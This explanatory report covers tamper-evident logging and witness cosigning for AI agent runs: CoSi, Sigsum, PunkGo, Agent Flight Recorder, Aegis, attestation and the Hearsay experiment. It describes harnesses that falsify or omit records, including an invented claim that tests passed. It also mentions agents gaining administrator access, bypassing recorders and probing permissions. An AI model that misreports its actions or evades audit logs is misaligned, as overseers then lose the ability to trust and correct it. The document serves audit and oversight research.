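Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses, so that nobody could corrupt enough of them. Thousands of separate signatures would be bulky and slow to check, so their system, CoSi, combines them into one. Each witness i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key G^(xᵢ), where G is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back to the exponent. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and sends G^(vᵢ). The organisation multiplies these values to get V and computes

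c = H(V ‖ S)

Each witness answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the organisation adds the answers to get r. The combined signature is the pair (c, r). With X for the product of the witnesses' public keys, the reader checks that

c = H(G^r · X^c ‖ S)

This holds because the secret keys cancel out in the exponent, which leaves V. If every witness takes part, the signature is less than 100 bytes, however many witnesses there are. If some are offline, the signature lists them and the reader leaves their keys out of X. The prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds. Adding it to Google's software for certificate logs required changing only 315 lines in the log server.

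The networks running in 2026 have far fewer witnesses, and a log simply attaches their individual signatures.

### How many of five witnesses have to collude

Suppose five witnesses, A to E, cosign the support firm's log, and readers accept any tree head with at least three cosignatures. The firm wants the shop to accept a history with a $45 refund and the payment company to accept one with a $450 refund.

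The two histories need six cosignatures between them, so at least one of the five witnesses has to sign both. An honest witness won't, because neither history extends the other, so the firm can't get both cosigned if all five are honest. But one dishonest witness is enough. If C is willing to sign anything, A, B and C can cosign one history while C, D and E cosign the other. Each reader then has a head with three valid cosignatures, even though the four honest witnesses followed the rules.

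If readers require cosignatures from k of n witnesses, any two sets of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. Two conflicting versions of the log can both get enough cosignatures only if all the shared witnesses are dishonest. With three of five, that means at least one dishonest witness.

The three-of-five rule protects better against a head that no honest witness has seen, because three dishonest witnesses would have to cosign it. When only C is dishonest, A and B have a record of one history, and D and E have a record of the other. If B and D ever compare their heads, they will find that the two are incompatible and that the firm signed both.

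| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two conflicting histories | Dishonest witnesses needed for a head no honest witness has seen | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring more cosignatures makes cheating harder, but it also makes it easier for a few witnesses to stop the log by refusing to sign or going offline. Syta and colleagues cite a standard result that if up to f witnesses may be dishonest, there should be at least 3f + 1 witnesses in total, and readers should require 2f + 1 cosignatures. To tolerate two dishonest witnesses, a log needs seven witnesses and a threshold of five. If those two refuse to sign, the other five can still reach the threshold.

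*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a witness protocol that can prevent split views without the witnesses having to communicate with one another. Earlier proposals only detected split views afterwards. As the three-of-five example shows, prevention depends heavily on the threshold. If readers set it too low, one dishonest witness may be enough to defeat the protection.

### Witnesses in 2026

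The shared infrastructure is still new. Sigsum, a free software project, runs a system for logging software signatures. Developers can submit their signatures to its logs, and users can refuse a download whose signature isn't in a cosigned log. Releases of *age*, a file encryption program, and GNU inetutils, a set of networking tools, come with proofs of logging.

A Sigsum *policy* lists the logs and witnesses a reader accepts and the number of cosignatures required. In December 2025, Sigsum released its first built-in policy that uses production logs and witnesses. It has two logs and three witnesses (Sigsum, 2025). Other operators are at an earlier stage.

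| Operator | Witnesses | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Glasklar Teknik | One in production | Keeps a Sigsum log |
| Mullvad VPN | One in production | Keeps a Sigsum log |
| Tillitis | One in production | Has the same parent company as Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad |
| Google's TrustFabric team | One for development and one for staging, with a production witness in preparation | Keeps certificate logs |
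| IPng Networks | One for testing and one for staging, with a production witness under construction | Keeps certificate logs |
| Geomys | One for staging | Keeps certificate logs |

A staging witness is a rehearsal for a production one. Google monitors its staging witness, but an outage doesn't page anyone.

Capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The shared protocol can handle large numbers of rarely active logs, and witness operators can use common lists of logs to cosign. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. A support firm with one modest log of its agents' actions would add little load.

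Most of the logs that witnesses have cosigned so far concern software. OmniWitness, an earlier network started by the TrustFabric team, covered six groups of logs, according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*. They included logs of Go package checksums, Android system software, Linux firmware and signatures recorded by Sigstore, a service for signing software. Sigstore planned to attach cosignatures to entries in Rekor v2, a new version of its log, but is keeping the old version as the default for the foreseeable future.

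A draft standard for agents, posted in August 2026 at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, is closer to the refund case. It assumes that the party adding entries also keeps the log, as the support firm does, and defines a witness as somebody else who checks that successive tree heads are consistent. Figuera proposes publishing the services' signed receipts in a cosigned log.

Google's planned Merkle Tree Certificates would bring cosigning to far more people. Chrome expects to require a cosignature from the certificate authority and one from a *mirror*, which keeps a copy of the authority's log and must belong to a different organisation, though the details aren't final (DeBlasio, 2026, *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*). One outside cosignature can't rule out two conflicting histories, because the authority could use a different honest mirror for each, but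 monitors who read both mirrors could find the conflict.

### Independence

The calculation for three of five assumes that the witnesses are independent. In January 2025, while preparing a release of inetutils, the programmer Simon Josefsson drafted a policy that required cosignatures from three of five witnesses. All five were ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines from Google's TrustFabric team. If that team were dishonest, or somebody took over its software updates, all five could fail together, so the policy protected against those risks no better than a single witness would.

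Rasmus Dahlberg of Sigsum suggested requiring cosignatures from eight of the fifteen devices then running. This would help if someone stole or broke into a few of them, but it would still depend on Google. Trusted custodians around the world keep the devices, but transparency.dev acknowledges that Google's TrustFabric team is the single "reputational unit" behind them. At the time, the Sigsum log that Josefsson wanted to use had no other witnesses.

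Sigsum's production policy replaced Google's devices with witnesses from three companies, all of which belong to the same parent. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Two of the three companies also keep the logs. The policy gives some protection against an outsider who breaks into one company, because the other two have their own witnesses. It gives much less if the parent company is dishonest or comes under pressure.

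Sharing a machine can also reduce independence. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says its staging witness runs on the same computer as its production certificate logs. That is reasonable for a test, but anyone who took over the computer would control both. Chrome's plan relies on separate organisations from the same industry. DeBlasio writes that there are few incentives to run a certificate log, so Google expects certificate authorities to run mirrors for one another, at least initially. Competition may make them less willing to cover for each other, but they also share an interest in not being too strict.

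Readers can write rules that account for such ties. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into groups, for example by region, and requiring enough cosignatures from enough groups. The shop could count all witnesses with the same owner as one. It should also choose the witnesses itself, because the support firm might pick its own subsidiaries or companies that depend on it for business.

Somebody has to decide which witnesses a reader can accept, because a dishonest log keeper could otherwise enrol any number of fake ones.

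### Gossip between readers

Readers can also detect a split view through gossip, by comparing tree heads with one another. Anyone can take part, since the keeper's own signatures are the evidence. But gossip detects a split view only after readers have accepted the heads, and it fails if an attacker controls a reader's network and blocks contact with others. A cosigned head protects such a reader too, but the log has to communicate with its witnesses before publishing each head. Syta and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

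The original design of Certificate Transparency did not specify a gossip method, and several researchers proposed one. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), browsers exchange information through the websites they visit. The paper argues that even a country-wide firewall would probably not hide a split view for long, because one user who travelled abroad could carry the evidence out.

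The last draft of *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) describes three gossip methods that the IETF's working group considered. In the first, browsers return certificate timestamps to the websites that sent them. In the second, browsers and websites pool tree heads. In the third, a browser reports to an auditor it trusts. The draft expired in July 2018. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023) reports that the IETF abandoned the work and that no browser is known to have implemented gossip. Browsers don't normally communicate with each other and have no obvious way to find one another.

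Google instead built a check that goes through its own servers (Stark and Thompson, 2020, *Opt-in SCT Auditing*). Chrome now takes a small sample of connections and checks whether Google has seen their certificates in the logs. By default, the query doesn't reveal to Google exactly which certificate is being checked, and Chrome uploads the details only if one seems to be missing. This can expose a log that left out a certificate it had promised to include, but readers have to trust Google to tell them. An attacker who controls the network may also be able to block Chrome's report.

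Gossip does work on a smaller scale. Go programmers can upload the tree head stored on their computer to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, which compares it with Source Spotter's own view of Go's log of package checksums. That log had just over 50 million entries in February 2026. The service is run by Ayer, whose monitor found the flipped bit in Yeti 2022. Users have to run the upload command themselves, and probably few do.

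*VCT* (2026), a system for keeping verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, applies gossip to one user's own devices. The user's phone and laptop connect over an encrypted channel and compare their latest signed records of the account. Conversations pause during the comparison so the records don't change. Using one person's devices avoids the difficulty browsers have, because the devices can find each other.

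The refund case is closer to that situation than to the web. The shop, the payment company and the auditor know each other, and could compare tree heads by email once a day. For a log with so few readers, gossip may adequately replace a network of witnesses, as long as somebody makes the comparison.

### Entries that no witness can vouch for

A witness checks that a log has only grown, and transparency.dev stresses that it doesn't check what the entries contain. If the harness records a refund of $450 as $45, or never records it, five honest witnesses will still cosign the log. Syta and colleagues encourage witnesses to make other quick, automatic checks, such as whether a statement's timestamp is plausible. For software, a witness might even rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the released version. No comparable check would show that a refund took place,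 and a witness would have to see the entries to judge them.

Somebody else therefore has to read the log, and that person needs to see the same version as everyone else. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* notes that a log could cut monitors off from other readers by splitting the tree or giving the monitors an outdated view. It adds that monitors may need more cosignatures than ordinary readers, but how they would get them is still under discussion. In the refund case, the shop and its auditor should at least rely on the same witnesses. If they used separate sets, the firm could show each set a different history even if every witness were honest.

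Entries are also unprotected until witnesses cosign a head that covers them. Suppose the support firm collects cosignatures at the start of every hour. If the agent issues a refund at 9:05, the firm can still change or drop the entry until 10:00 without contradicting any cosigned head. An agent's whole run would usually fit between two rounds of cosigning, as it would between two of journald's seals.

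The firm could ask for cosignatures more often. Syta and colleagues built a timestamping service that held a signing round every ten seconds for all the requests received since the last round. If the payment company accepted only requests that were already in a cosigned log, the agent would have to wait for the witnesses every time. With a three-of-five rule, it could not issue refunds while three witnesses were offline.

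The firm might also stop asking for cosignatures. Each cosignature includes the time, so the shop would notice that the latest cosigned head was several hours old. It couldn't tell from this alone whether the firm was hiding something or its server had crashed.

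## Tamper-evident logs built for agent runs

In 2026 several researchers built hash chains and Merkle trees into logs designed for agents. Unlike a log of system calls, such a log can record what the model proposed, who approved it and what result came back. Most of the cryptography comes from older systems. The designs differ in where the entries come from and in how long the operator can change them before an outsider holds a hash of them.

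### A log on the owner's computer

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, keeps this record in a Merkle tree of the kind Certificate Transparency uses. PunkGo runs as an ordinary program alongside the agent, not as part of the operating system, although Zhang calls it a kernel.

The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough budget left. PunkGo then adds an entry to the tree and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. The owner can set rules that hold certain actions until a person approves them. PunkGo logs both the request and the person's answer, so in the refund case the agent could not record the manager's approval by itself.

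However, PunkGo does not carry out the actions itself. The agent runs a command, then reports the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the report's format, but not whether the hashes match any real input or output. Zhang acknowledges that the log holds what agents claim to have done, and compares it to a certificate log, which records certificates without evaluating them. The comparison is a little generous, because a certificate, unlike an agent's report, is itself the evidence.

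Completeness is limited in the same way. Zhang gives a proof sketch that every permitted action within the budget gets an entry, but this covers only actions that the agent submits. PunkGo relies on other software to confine the agent, so an agent that has another way to run commands could use it without leaving an entry.

PunkGo also, by design, does not log actions it refuses for lack of permission. Zhang expects the budget to discourage agents from probing for weaknesses, and suggests logging refusals as an option. An auditor would probably want that option, since Nian and colleagues' email case depended entirely on a blocked first attempt.

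Zhang tested PunkGo on a desktop computer. In one test, PunkGo received 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, and logged only the other 15. In another, Zhang changed a stored entry directly in the database, and the entry's inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on its type, and PunkGo could record about 400 actions per second, enough for one person's agents. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long and took 19 milliseconds to generate, because PunkGo loads every hash in the tree each time. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long.

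Zhang still had the original root and so could detect the altered entry. In normal use, an outsider has no root to compare until the owner exports part of the log, so Zhang excludes anyone with administrator rights from the threat model.

This exclusion is reasonable for protecting the owner from the agent, unless the agent becomes an administrator, as agents did on OpenAI's cluster. But Zhang also wants people to be able to prove to others what their agents did. The owner of a personal computer is its administrator, so a customer in a dispute with the owner has little reason to trust the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit when it describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which logs policy decisions about AI systems, as "a local evidence mechanism, not a transparency ecosystem".

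### Publishing hashes on a blockchain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, address disputes between organisations that do not trust each other's servers. Their recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and writes an entry with eight fields for each action. For the $450 refund, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Content for the refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | The refund of $450 that the model proposed |
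| Policy evaluation | The result of the fraud check, and the version of the rule |
| Human approval | The manager's identity, the question shown and the time of the answer |
| Execution | The request that the harness sent to the payment company |
| Effects | The payment company's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the order and the refund policy that the agent had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and its tools |
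| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, if there was one |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an auditor check whether the harness sent what the model proposed. The entry also includes the action's effects, so the recorder can complete it only after the action.

The recorder leaves out the model's chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues give several reasons, including privacy and model providers' contracts, which may forbid logging it. But investigators may need the agents' reasoning, as they did to establish the motive for the Hugging Face intrusion.

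The entries form a hash chain. After every batch of, say, 100 entries, the recorder also builds a Merkle tree over them and combines its root, Mₜ, with the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then posts Rₜ to a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single company can rewrite it. The ledger also shows which account posted the hash and when. The operator keeps the entries' contents in encrypted form. Each entry has its own decryption key, so the operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

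In the refund case, the support firm would control both the account that posts the hashes and the master key for the entries, so an auditor would still need the firm's cooperation. If the firm loses or withholds an entry, the posted hash shows that a log existed, but the auditor cannot recover its contents from the hash.

The batch size determines how soon a hash becomes public. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 postings on a test network, then estimated prices for Ethereum, a large blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it.

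| Entries per batch | Time to fill a batch at one entry per second | Cost of 100,000 entries on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

A refund agent might work more slowly than this. At five tool calls per request, it would take 20 requests to fill a batch of 100, which could take a small shop all day. The firm could change the entries until the batch was full. Batches of ten would shorten the wait to two requests and still be cheap on the second network.

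The researchers tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. With only a hash chain, their verifier detected edited or deleted entries at nine of the ten positions and missed the last entry, which has no successor. With Merkle trees, it detected them at all ten. It detected a second version of the log only with the hashes on the blockchain. These rates hold only if the verifier has the right evidence to compare against. If an intruder removes the most recent entries, for example, an auditor needs a copy from another machine.

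The full system added a median of 48 microseconds per entry, though the slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder signs a transaction at the end of each batch. Most of the test data was synthetic, but 38 events came from real runs of a coding agent and served as a check.

The separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log for one policy check returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the new log's policy field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so other investigations may benefit less.

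Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a blockchain because the alternatives require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust, such as a timestamping authority, the keeper of a transparency log or the holder of a signing key. They did not test these alternatives, but concede that they may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already agree on an auditor. The shop and the support firm could name a witness in their contract, so they would gain little from a blockchain. It would be more useful to a company that had never dealt with the firm before the dispute, though that company would still need a reliable way to learn which account belongs to the firm.

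The researchers assume that the host is honest until an intruder takes it over. They explicitly do not aim for completeness. An auditor can detect a missing batch, but not an action within a batch that never reached the recorder. The researchers also warn that an operator may delay its postings, so someone has to check that they arrive on time.

### A proposed record format

A common format would make it easier for auditors to compare logs from different harnesses. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, and not a standard. The IETF's website listed the first version, from March, as an individual's draft with no place in its standards process. The second version, from 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it.

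Each record lists the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, its outcome and the time. It also contains a hash of the previous record. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

The first version did not require a record to state whether the harness had written it before or after the action, so a log written entirely afterwards could follow the format without showing that any check had taken place in time. The second version requires records to state this, and a harness must record a refusal before the action would have happened. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the draft calls for two records of any action that moves money or changes something outside the system, one for the decision and one for the result.

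This would help an auditor of the refund agent see that the approval came before the payment. But the recording software fills in the field itself, so the auditor would need other evidence to confirm the order, such as a timestamp from an outside authority on the first record. Sharif estimates that requesting such a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

For privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool's parameters instead of the parameters, so the record of the refund call need not show whether the agent asked for $450 or $45. The auditor could get the original request from the firm's other storage and check it against the hash. Without that copy, the auditor might not be able to tell whether the rule for refunds above $400 applied. Zhao finds a similar gap in AIMS, a draft on agent authorisation that has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. The minimum audit fields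 in AIMS include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

Sharif's draft allows agents with little or no verified identity to write their own records. For other agents, it recommends a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, that signs with its own key. The draft states that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but that depends on who runs it. A gateway on the support firm's server may be independent of the agent but not of the firm. An appendix recommends that somebody other than the operator control an append-only copy of the log, but one of its examples is a compliance team, which could be part of the operator's company.

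### The cost of checking a call before it runs

If a harness has to write a record before each action, the agent has to wait. Nian and colleagues report the delay for Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain. In 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference.

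The 8.3 milliseconds include the time spent analysing the call and applying the policy. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its developers selected, and it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. Unlike PunkGo, it records blocked calls. It also records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind the request.

Nian and colleagues also scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and found 617 security problems, 269 of which they classed as critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. The researchers argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not examine the quality of the logs. The audit of sixteen frameworks in *Hearsay* examined the records themselves.

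Their third measurement concerns runs whose logs are missing. As each agent writes, their method slightly biases its word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was correct only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

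This method could help an auditor identify which of several agents drafted an email to a customer. It would not show whether the refund went through or whether anybody had approved it, and it cannot repair an altered log. The operator also has to set it up before the run. All three measurements come from the researchers' own tools, which they have not yet used for a complete audit of a single system.

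### Hardware that attests to the logging code

An operator could also run an altered version of the logging program, but trusted hardware can make this detectable. A *trusted execution environment* is an area where a processor shields code and data from other software, including the operating system. Phones use such areas to store keys and check fingerprints, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that these environments also allow *remote attestation*, which lets someone who cannot inspect a machine verify that it is running the expected program.

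*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes what such a report contains. Remote attestation could work as follows in the refund case.

1. The support firm shows the shop its logging program. The shop examines it and works out the hash that the processor should report.
2. The shop sends the firm's machine a new random number.
3. The processor returns a signed report with the random number and a hash of the code and settings with which the protected area started.
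4. The shop checks the signature using the chip manufacturer's certificates, then compares the hash and the number with its own. The number prevents the firm from reusing an old report.

If everything matches, the shop has evidence that a genuine processor started the approved program. The program could also keep its signing key in the protected area, where the firm could not copy it. This would close the largest gap in forward-secure logging.

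Some systems already protect logs from their own keepers in this way. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives two examples, the Confidential Consortium Framework and Nimble, in which protected code controls updates and tracks the log's latest state. Data on disk is outside the protected area, so the program has to encrypt it and check that nobody has changed it.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) links a report on the software to the actions that the software recorded, which the report does not show by itself. A security chip signs a hash of the action's outcome together with a random number. It also signs hashes of the components that the computer loaded when it started. Sokolov used a stand-in for the hash of the AI model and ran four tests.

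| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected hashes and a new random number | Attested |
| A different hash in place of the model's | Contested |
| An old report in response to a new number | Expired |
| A false outcome alongside a genuine report | Rejected |

Sokolov used a software emulation of the chip and an invented action, so the tests show that the steps work together but not how secure they would be on real hardware. For many agents, the steps also wouldn't let an auditor reproduce the model's output, because models often generate text partly at random and may give a different answer when run again on the same input.

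Attestation identifies a program but does not establish that it works correctly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment will run whatever code it receives. If the logging program has a bug that drops some refunds, the shop will still get a valid attestation report.

The shop also has to know what the program does, but the firm may want to keep its code secret. If it does, attestation alone cannot convince the shop that the program has any particular property, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model, itself running in a trusted execution environment, reads the code and publishes an assessment tied to the code's hash. The shop would then depend on how well that model finds faults.

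The hash also describes the program only at launch, so it would still be correct if somebody hijacked the program while it was running. Sokolov adds that the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer and whoever checks the reports. The reports also don't cover the AI model unless the operator has included it in the measurements, which not all operators do.

Finally, some actions might bypass the attested program. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, so an auditor could check that it was an unmodified, published version. They think this would make bypassing the recorder harder, but not impossible. They and Zhang both leave trusted hardware to future work.

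### Where the operator is dishonest

| Design | Who writes the entries | Who holds the signing key | What an outsider receives | Dishonest party excluded by assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | A program on the owner's computer, from the agent's reports | The same program | Nothing until the owner exports entries | Anyone with administrator rights |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The operator's recorder | One hash per batch, and entries if the operator discloses them | An operator that controls the host from the start |
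| Agent Audit Trail draft | The agent or a separate component | Whichever of them writes the record, if it signs at all | Whatever the operator passes on | A separate component that falsifies records |

Suppose the support firm wants to change the logged refund from $450 to $45. If it runs PunkGo on its own server, it can rebuild the log at any time, and the cryptography won't expose the change unless someone else has kept an earlier root. With Agent Flight Recorder, the firm can change the entry undetected only until the batch's hash is on the blockchain. After that, the shop can detect the change if it can get the entry and its proof. A firm that follows the Agent Audit Trail draft might be in either position, depending on whether it sends hashes to an outsider.

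In all three designs, the firm could also record $45 in the log from the beginning. Attested logging code would make this harder, because a program altered to write a false amount would have a different hash.

Zhao lists two things that an auditor should ask for when a company claims that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", though Zhao thinks no evidence can establish "tamper-proof". One is a checkpoint, such as a recent hash, held by another party. Agent Flight Recorder provides this by posting its hashes publicly. The other is a record that the agent does not write, which the auditor can use to check that the logs are complete. None of the three designs includes a second record from outside the operator's control. For refunds, the payment company has such a record, and Figuera proposes that services like it sign receipts for the calls they receive.

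## The Hearsay experiment: checking an agent's record against a second one

An auditor who suspects that a record is false needs another account of the same run to compare it with. Dai and colleagues measured how much that comparison reveals and how well readers judge records without it. They call a record *hearsay* if only the harness wrote it, because the reader then has only the harness's word. The study first appeared in September 2026, and a November revision added several of the tests described here.

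### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

The study begins with the source code of sixteen frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. It leaves out Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

Dai and colleagues scored sixteen frameworks on ten properties. Nine of these help people who are present when the agent runs, such as developers who want to add a feature, and the frameworks averaged 71% on them. None of the frameworks had the tenth, a tamper-evident record that someone who wasn't there can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log for auditing, but a reader would have to trust the framework that wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing comparable.

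A separate scale rated the records of individual sessions. Fourteen frameworks received the lowest score because they kept no lasting record, or because they rewrote or deleted parts of their records in normal operation. The other two only added to their records, and one of these also computed a checksum over its own entries. No framework had a *second writer*, a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the run.

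AI models did most of the scoring. Claude Sonnet 5 scored every property three times without being told what the researchers expected, and it had to cite a file and line for each score. A DeepSeek model then repeated the audit and also found no framework with a record that outsiders can check. Two people re-scored 33 other items, and their scores matched the model's on 26, slightly below the researchers' 80% minimum. That sample did not include the tamper-evident record, so the central finding depends mainly on the models' scores, though anyone can look up the lines they cited.

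### Records that are false from the start

To test a hash chain against a dishonest harness, the researchers modified aider, an open-source coding agent, so that it wrote false records during the run. In 14 runs, the modified harness left out the model's first reply. In 14 others, it added a closing statement that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The model never wrote this statement. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

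A record can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model requested, 37 were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the 28 runs had at least one gap. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of the missing calls, usually because the model had requested several at once. It reported these rejections to the model but recorded neither the requests nor the rejections. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls.

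A rejected call probably changed nothing on the machine, but an auditor may still need to know about it, as with the blocked first email in Nian and colleagues' example. Among 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses in the study, the researchers found 33 that could mislead a reader in similar ways, and SWE-agent wrote 31 of them.

### What readers can learn from one record

People who evaluate agents increasingly depend on such records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark's pass or fail result can hide shortcuts and even dangerous actions, so evaluators also have to analyse the logs. Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader can work out when the log itself may be wrong.

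The Hearsay experiment used five harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) and fourteen programming tasks. In each task, a program had a fault that made a test fail. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changed data anyway, and six came from bugs in established open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, which gave 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. The agent's model was Claude Sonnet 5 in every run.

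Three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then read the records. Each reader received the harness's record and two files from the benchmark containing the failing test's output before the run and the final code changes. The reader had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it and cite passages as evidence.

For each citation, the reader also stated whether the passage was corroborated or only the agent's own account. Fixed rules then classified the same citation by the source of the passage. They counted tool output as corroboration, but not a statement by the agent that all checks had passed.

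For another test, the researchers made 115 pairs of records, each with an original and a copy in which they had removed, rewritten or invented one item. They kept revising the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, identified the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The readers saw one version at a time and had to say whether it had been altered. Human volunteers did the same, with three people judging each version. Five other volunteers tried to name the faults in 14 of the runs.

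| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence corroborated under the rules | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

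The records clearly helped, because models given only the final code named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs. The success rates depend on which model grades the answers, so the researchers used the majority verdict of three. Individual graders put Claude Sonnet 5's success rate between 72% and 97%. Claude Sonnet 5 may also have had an advantage because it was reading about runs it had driven itself. It named the fault in 83% of runs when DeepSeek V4 Pro drove the agent and 88% when GPT-5.5 did.

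All three models overrated their evidence, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. Even the lower figures in the table overstate the strength of the evidence, because most of the tool output reached the reader through the harness, which could have changed it. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to text that the harness had not written, all of it in the two files from the benchmark. A reader can therefore reach the right answer with little evidence that would still be reliable if the harness could not be trusted.

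No reader detected alterations reliably. Gemini flagged most of the altered copies, but it also flagged 42% of the originals. Placeholders that the researchers had inserted to shorten repetitive records accounted for about ten percentage points of that 42%. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 5% of the originals but missed half of the alterations. Even a 5% false alarm rate would be a problem in practice, because if one record in a hundred were false, more than nine in ten of the model's warnings would be about accurate records.

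Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers also gave two of the models the false aider records, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 objected to all 14 records with the invented statement about the tests. It objected to 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest records, so it could hardly tell these two groups apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro objected to more of the honest records than of those with a missing reply.

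Claude Sonnet 5's answers also depended on the question. When the researchers had asked only what happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's report in all 14 cases. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log may get a summary that repeats a false entry, even if the same model would have found the entry suspicious when asked about it.

### Adding a second writer

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment to get anything done, whatever it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues' second writer observes both. It passes messages between the harness and the model, logging every request and reply, and it also logs every process that starts on the machine and every file that changes. The researchers call this second account the *ledger* and store it outside the harness's reach, as a hash chain with public timestamps. A small program also copies the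 harness's record as it is written, so any later edit to the file shows up directly.

The comparison splits both accounts into units, such as one reply from the model, one request for a tool or one tool output. If L is the set of units in the ledger, R is the set in the record, and E is the text that a harness may legitimately add by itself, the two checks are roughly:

possible omissions = L − R

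possible inventions = R − L − E

The minus sign means removing every unit that also appears in the next set. A rewritten unit counts as a possible invention because its new wording is not in the ledger.

One of the false aider records lacked the model's first reply. The ledger contained that reply, so the check for omissions reported it. In a record with the invented statement, the claim about passing tests came after the model's last reply. The ledger contained nothing after that reply, so the check for inventions reported the claim. The checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

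In the refund case, the ledger would contain the model's request for a $450 refund. If the harness recorded $45, the $450 request would be missing from the record and the $45 request would be missing from the ledger.

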